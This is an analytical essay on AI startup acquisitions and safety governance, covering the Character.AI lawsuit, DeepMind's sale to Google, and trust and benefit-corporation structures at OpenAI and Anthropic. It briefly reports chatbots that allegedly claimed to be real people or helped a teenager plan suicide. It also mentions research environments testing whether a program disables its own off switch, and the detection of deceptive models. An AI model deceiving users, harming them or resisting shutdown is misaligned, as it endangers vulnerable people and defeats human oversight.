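In May 2023, Google agreed to supply Character.AI with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The startup raised $193 million around the same time and launched a mobile app. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Garcia alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and designed characters that insisted they were real people.

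Setzer began using the app in April 2023. He became withdrawn, and his parents sent him to a therapist who did not know about the app. His last messages were to one of its characters. Google's deal came five months after he died, so the founders' departure can't have contributed to his death. They were still in charge when the company made the design choices at issue.

Garcia also alleged that the founders started Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then returned through a deal that left "a shell of a company." If so, the startup took risks that its eventual acquirer would not take under its own name, which would be an extreme case of the discouragement claim. But the founders stayed away for almost three years and raised money from outside investors, so they may simply have wanted to release a product that Google wouldn't let them release. No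 court has decided which account is right.

### The claims against Google

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, two months after the deal. Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it held only a licence and owned no part of the startup, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

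In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including two theories of Google's liability. The first was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating its component into a product, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and provided computing power that the product could not have existed without.

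The second theory was that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Conway found it plausible that Google knew, because its own researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA. She also found that Google had tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs, so they were more than routine services that any customer could buy.

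In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman questions the inference about knowledge. He points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to fix the problems. Evidence of such fixes could have changed the result later. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling and called the two companies "entirely separate," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

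Both theories depend on what Google did before August 2024. The judge did not hold that licensing a startup's technology and hiring its founders makes a company responsible for the startup's product. A large company that had never supplied the startup with technology or special computing services would have a stronger defence. But many buyers have earlier ties to the startup. Nvidia, for example, had invested in the chip startup Enfabrica two years before it paid more than $900 million to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and license its technology (Shibu, 2025, *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*).

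In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before it reached trial, along with four cases brought by other families, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. If Google paid part of the settlement, the hiring and licensing deal did not fully protect it from the cost of lawsuits over Character.AI's product. Future buyers can't tell from the public record how large that cost was.

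### Safety changes at Character.AI

Most of the known safeguards for young users came after the Google deal. The week Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors, a reminder that its characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour of use. It also described a new pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line, and said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and began offering parents weekly reports on their children's use in March 2025. In November 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

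These changes are evidence that a startup can still improve its safety after losing its founders. The remaining managers did more to protect children than the founders had, although the timing suggests that they acted mainly because of lawsuits and public criticism. Some of the retrofits were also much harder on the business than others. A pop-up takes little work to add, whereas excluding minors from the main product means giving up users. The company excluded them 21 months after Setzer's death.

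Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 shows how much value had left the company. The winning bid for its app was $24.7 million, less than 1 percent of the $2.7 billion in the Google deal, which had let its investors cash out two years earlier. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points to the company's struggle to earn revenue as well as the lawsuits, so the deal may not have caused the failure, and Character.AI might have failed sooner without Google's money.

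### Whether the teams end up somewhere safer

Defenders of licence-and-hire deals argue that they rescue teams that have run out of money and move them to companies with larger safety staffs. The first claim is well supported in some cases. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* reports that Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 AI chips, and lost the cluster when it couldn't raise the money. Building competitive models had also become too expensive for Adept. A startup in that position might have cut its safety staff even without a deal.

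The Groq deal is harder to explain as a rescue. Investors had valued the company at $6.9 billion three months earlier, according to Augment's *What Nvidia Buys Without Buying the Company*, and Nvidia reportedly paid about three times that valuation. The remaining company has since been seeking $650 million to rebuild.

The best evidence that a large company can be more cautious is Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021. The engineers behind it released a similar product within a year of leaving. But Google refused before ChatGPT started a race among AI developers, and it had released its own chatbot well before the engineers returned in 2024. *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a family is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. One unproven allegation isn't enough to judge whether Google is more or less careful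 than the startups it hires from, but a larger safety staff does not rule out such claims.

None of the companies has published figures on how many safety specialists moved in these deals or what they worked on afterward. Some may not have stayed long, since Benkert and colleagues cite studies finding that acquihired employees leave at a higher rate than regular hires. Siegel Singh argues that unreviewed deals reduce safety by concentrating control of AI, but gives no measurements. Researchers could test both views by tracking where a startup's safety staff went and comparing incidents per user in its product before and after the deal.

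Even if the engineers work more safely at the large company, the startup's existing users don't automatically benefit. People had downloaded Character.AI's app more than 10 million times by November 2024, and those who kept using it after the founders left relied on Character.AI's own safety staff.

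## Sale terms and ownership structures meant to protect safety work

Character.AI's users had no say in who would look after the app once its founders went back to Google. Founders who worry about this can put safety conditions in the sale contract, or set up the company before a sale so that someone other than its investors can refuse a buyer. The best-known attempt to set safety conditions by contract was in DeepMind's sale to Google.

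### What DeepMind asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600 million in January 2014, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. He was in a strong position because DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell.

An anonymous source told Hodson that the companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under the agreement, an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI is a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task a person can. Another anonymous source said DeepMind's three founders sat on the board. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) puts the board's first meeting in early 2016, two years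 after the sale, and calls its members and discussions a mystery.

The founders also wanted to keep DeepMind's work out of weapons. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the purchase agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Neither company has published the agreement.

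### How the conditions fared

DeepMind's health division was the first part of the company to lose its independence. The division built an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and an outside panel reviewed its work. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who ran the division, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. Google absorbed the division in November 2018. DeepMind said that hospital contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

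The review panel had little power to object. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit over concerns that the panel was for show, according to people who spoke to Hodson. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed, pointing out that members could speak publicly because they had no duty of confidentiality to DeepMind.

DeepMind's managers then sought more independence for the whole company, proposing a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a newspaper investigation, reports that Google ended the talks in April 2021 and that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

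In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, but says the final deal made no binding concessions to employees' concerns. He resigned in June.

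These facts rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built | One anonymous source |
| The purchase agreement ruled out military use | Hassabis's own account |
| Hospitals got three days' notice of the move to Google | Answers to freedom of information requests |
| Google refused DeepMind more autonomy | Reporting by The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* |
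| Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance | Google's published principles |
| Google agreed to classified military work | A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson, in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon deal broke the 2014 agreement. The agreement may have covered only DeepMind's own technology, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. The parties may also have changed the terms. Outsiders cannot check, which is a weakness of private contracts.

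Enforcement was the larger problem, because once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both parties to any contract between them. The founders could threaten to leave, and many of their researchers might have followed, but that threat works only if they are willing to carry it out. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, then decided to build trust and keep a say in decisions. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but argues that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve.

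A founder could strengthen a sale condition that protects safety work by giving an outside body, such as a university, the right to collect a penalty if the buyer breaks it. Suppose the buyer must keep a safety team for three years at $5 million a year and expects the team to prevent $6 million in accident losses. The team then costs the buyer a net $9 million, so the buyer will gain by closing it unless the penalty exceeds that amount. The buyer will also offer about $9 million less for the company. A founder who cares only about money would never ask for this, so sale conditions mainly help founders who already want to protect safety.

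### The research Google paid for

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, which Google could easily afford to cover. That October, DeepMind opened a unit to study the social effects of AI, separate from the ethics board that Google had promised. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) presents the unit as part of technologists' responsibility for the results of their work.

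DeepMind's researchers also did technical safety work that didn't immediately lead to a product. In 2017, they published a set of simple environments that test for problems such as a program disabling its own off switch. The same year, they worked with OpenAI on training AI systems from people's judgments of which behavior is better, a method developers later used to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful.

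The sale may therefore have increased spending on safety research while reducing the founders' control over how Google used the technology. An independent DeepMind might have done the same research with less money, or turned to making games to pay its staff. Google's funding of safety work gives some support to the transfer claim, but that work was research, which does not determine which customers a company accepts.

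### Ways to limit who can buy a company

A startup can also restrict a sale long before a buyer appears. In Delaware, a merger normally needs approval from the board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes, so anyone who controls either can block it.

The simplest method is to give founders shares with extra votes. This lets them reject a buyer that is careless about safety even if their investors want to sell, but they could also use those votes to approve such a sale over their investors' objections.

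A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. When an ordinary company sells itself for cash, Delaware courts expect the directors to seek the best price. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to choose a $140 million bid from a buyer that will keep the safety team over a $150 million bid from one that won't. But members of the public can't sue them for choosing the higher bid, and the new owner can drop the public purpose after the sale. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported that it had given up that status by May 2024, well before SpaceX bought it.

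A profit cap limits how much investors can earn, so above a certain price they gain nothing from a higher bid. The cap has to be low to affect most sales. OpenAI let its first outside investors earn up to 100 times their money, but a fund that paid $20 million for 40 percent of a startup would earn back only three times its money, or $60 million, from a $150 million sale.

A company can let a trust elect some or all of its directors. Trustees who own no shares gain nothing personally from a sale, so they can judge a buyer by other standards.

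These methods restrict the purchase of a startup, but none prevents a large company from hiring the startup's staff. In 2025, Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, an AI startup that says its business model shields safety from short-term commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the startup, refused, and Meta instead hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

### Weiss's doubts about these structures

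*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, examines whether more AI startups should adopt ownership structures meant to protect safety work. The argument for them is that founders and investors profit from moving quickly, so someone without a financial stake should have the final say. Weiss considers the idea fragile but not hopeless. To work, it would have to change decisions about safety without making it too hard for startups to raise money and hire people.

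The first difficulty is that overseers with formal control may have little real power. A startup depends on investors for money, on large technology companies for computing power, and on its founders for knowledge. Any of them can pressure the overseers by threatening to withdraw. Even an overseer who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. Microsoft offered him and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which probably added to the pressure to reinstate him.

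Overseers may also know too little. A trustee who reads a two-page summary of test results may not see a weakness that is obvious to the engineer who built the model. Weiss distinguishes harm caused by putting profit first from harm caused by failing to notice a danger. Independent overseers help prevent the first but may be worse than the founders at preventing the second. When a bid arrives, they have a few weeks to find out how the buyer would treat the product, just as the buyer has a few weeks to assess the startup.

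Profit caps have less effect on large corporate investors, which often want early access to technology, new customers for their own services, or information about a company they may later work with. By 2024, Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. A cap on Microsoft's investment profits would not have reduced what it could earn by using that technology in its own products.

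A cap on investors' returns can weaken the financial case for safety work. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $400 million, which is also the cap. Some safety work would reduce the stake by $20 million now and have an even chance of later adding $100 million. Without the cap, the work is worth $30 million to the investor on average. With the cap, the investor loses $20 million if the work fails and only breaks even if it succeeds, an average loss of $10 million.

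Weiss also doubts that startups need special legal forms, because directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run. A startup can also give a safety-minded shareholder a contractual veto, which could cover a sale and suits small companies better than a trust does. Unusual structures put off investors. A famous startup can raise money anyway, but an ordinary one may not be able to. In a shorter piece for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss suggests that the structures may publicize a company's commitment to safety better than they enforce it.

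### OpenAI and Anthropic today

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019. In late 2024, it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and Elon Musk went to court. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the business, now a public benefit corporation. Investors and employees hold ordinary shares. OpenAI has not explained in detail what happened to the profit caps, though some observers say they are gone.

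The attorneys general reviewed the restructuring because states supervise charities, and they did not object to its final terms. DeepMind's founders had no comparable outside authority to appeal to when Google rejected their plans. Even so, OpenAI's caps apparently lasted only until investors wanted them removed, which suggests that a company that keeps needing money will find it hard to preserve a term its investors dislike.

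Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security, and the trust's arrangements are meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

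Anthropic added another layer of control when it listed its shares in November 2026. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes and is held by a company whose members are chief executive Dario Amodei and six others. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, those votes apply to general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. A buyer would therefore probably need the support of both the co-founders and a board that the trust mostly chose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

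For now, Anthropic's protection against an unwanted sale depends more on its founders than on independent overseers. Its public listing also makes selling the company less necessary, because it let investors sell their shares and gave Anthropic about $117 billion to spend.

Anthropic's suppliers could still have the kind of informal influence that worries Weiss, because the trust and the founders can refuse to sell the company but can't as easily refuse a demand from a supplier whose equipment its models need. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares around the time of the listing and, subject to conditions, still offers Anthropic another $10 billion in financing. Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments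 at roughly $800 billion.

### When safety is what the startup sells

Some startups make tools for testing or protecting other companies' AI. Safety work is their product, so investors can be drawn to fund it in the hope that the company will be acquired. But the buyer may keep the tools and staff for itself.

Haize Labs, founded in 2024, tested models for leading AI developers, sold evaluation and monitoring software to large companies, and ran a free program for small businesses. Beacon Software bought it in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum (Dina, 2026, *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*). Beacon, based in Toronto, owns 45 software firms serving customers such as campgrounds and builders. The Haize Labs team will become Beacon's applied AI research group, and Haize Labs' chief executive, Leonard Tang, will lead work on the AI system that Beacon uses across its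 companies.

More than 22,000 businesses and institutions use software from Beacon's companies, and few of them could have hired specialists to attack their AI agents. They may now get better protection than they would have bought. But it is unclear whether Haize Labs will keep testing models for AI developers, serve its other outside customers, or publish research.

Other purchases have left a startup's work available to outsiders. The networking equipment maker Cisco bought the AI security startup Robust Intelligence in 2024 and built its technology into a product for other companies. The team also continued to publish, and in January 2025 it and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Cisco did not compete with DeepSeek and had a security product to sell, so it had good commercial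 reasons to publish the unflattering result.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in 2026, creates a clearer conflict of interest. Promptfoo makes open-source tools that developers use to find weaknesses in AI applications, including applications built on models from OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source tools, so outsiders can still use them and inspect the code. But customers may trust Promptfoo's comparisons between models less now that OpenAI owns it. Google and OpenAI left Scale AI after Meta invested in it, and OpenAI's rivals may similarly be reluctant to show Promptfoo their unreleased products.

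The overall effect of such a sale on safety therefore depends on who the buyer is and how many other independent testers remain. If the leading developers have ten good testers, losing one to a company like Beacon reduces outside scrutiny only slightly, but if they have two, it may cut that scrutiny in half. These three sales are too few to show what usually happens.

### The case for more alignment startups

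Some AI safety researchers want many more startups that work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They argue that investors have far more money than the donors who fund nonprofit research, and that paying customers quickly show whether a tool is useful. Founders who sell their companies successfully can fund other founders. As models become more capable, large developers may pay high prices for alignment expertise they lack. On this view, the prospect of a sale brings more people and money into safety work.

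Critics fear that these startups will do what appeals to investors instead of what reduces risk. Suppose a startup can build a specialized testing tool with a 50 percent chance of making the company worth $20 million, or a general monitoring product with a 5 percent chance of making it worth $1 billion. The average values are $10 million and $50 million, so a fund with shares in 30 startups will prefer the monitoring product, even if the testing tool would catch more dangerous failures. The company then has a 95 percent chance of achieving little.

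Planning for a sale can also discourage publication. A startup that discovers how to detect a deceptive model may keep the method secret so that a buyer will pay more for it, whereas a nonprofit laboratory could publish it. Customers may also prefer a test that today's models can pass to a harder one that would reveal how future models might fail. Supporters respond that founders can look for patient investors and form a public benefit corporation from the start. Doing so makes the company's purpose clear to investors, but the founders still have to raise money for the next year's work.

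*Acquire and repurpose new AI startups for AI safety* suggests the opposite approach, in which an organisation with a social mission buys ordinary AI startups and directs their engineers toward safety research. Some founders might prefer such a buyer to a large technology company. The proposal acknowledges that the startup may need new managers and that employees who dislike the new mission may leave. Price is also a serious obstacle, because a charity would have to outbid companies that expect to profit from the same engineers. It could pay less for a startup that was running out of money, or hire the engineers directly and avoid buying a product it doesn't want.
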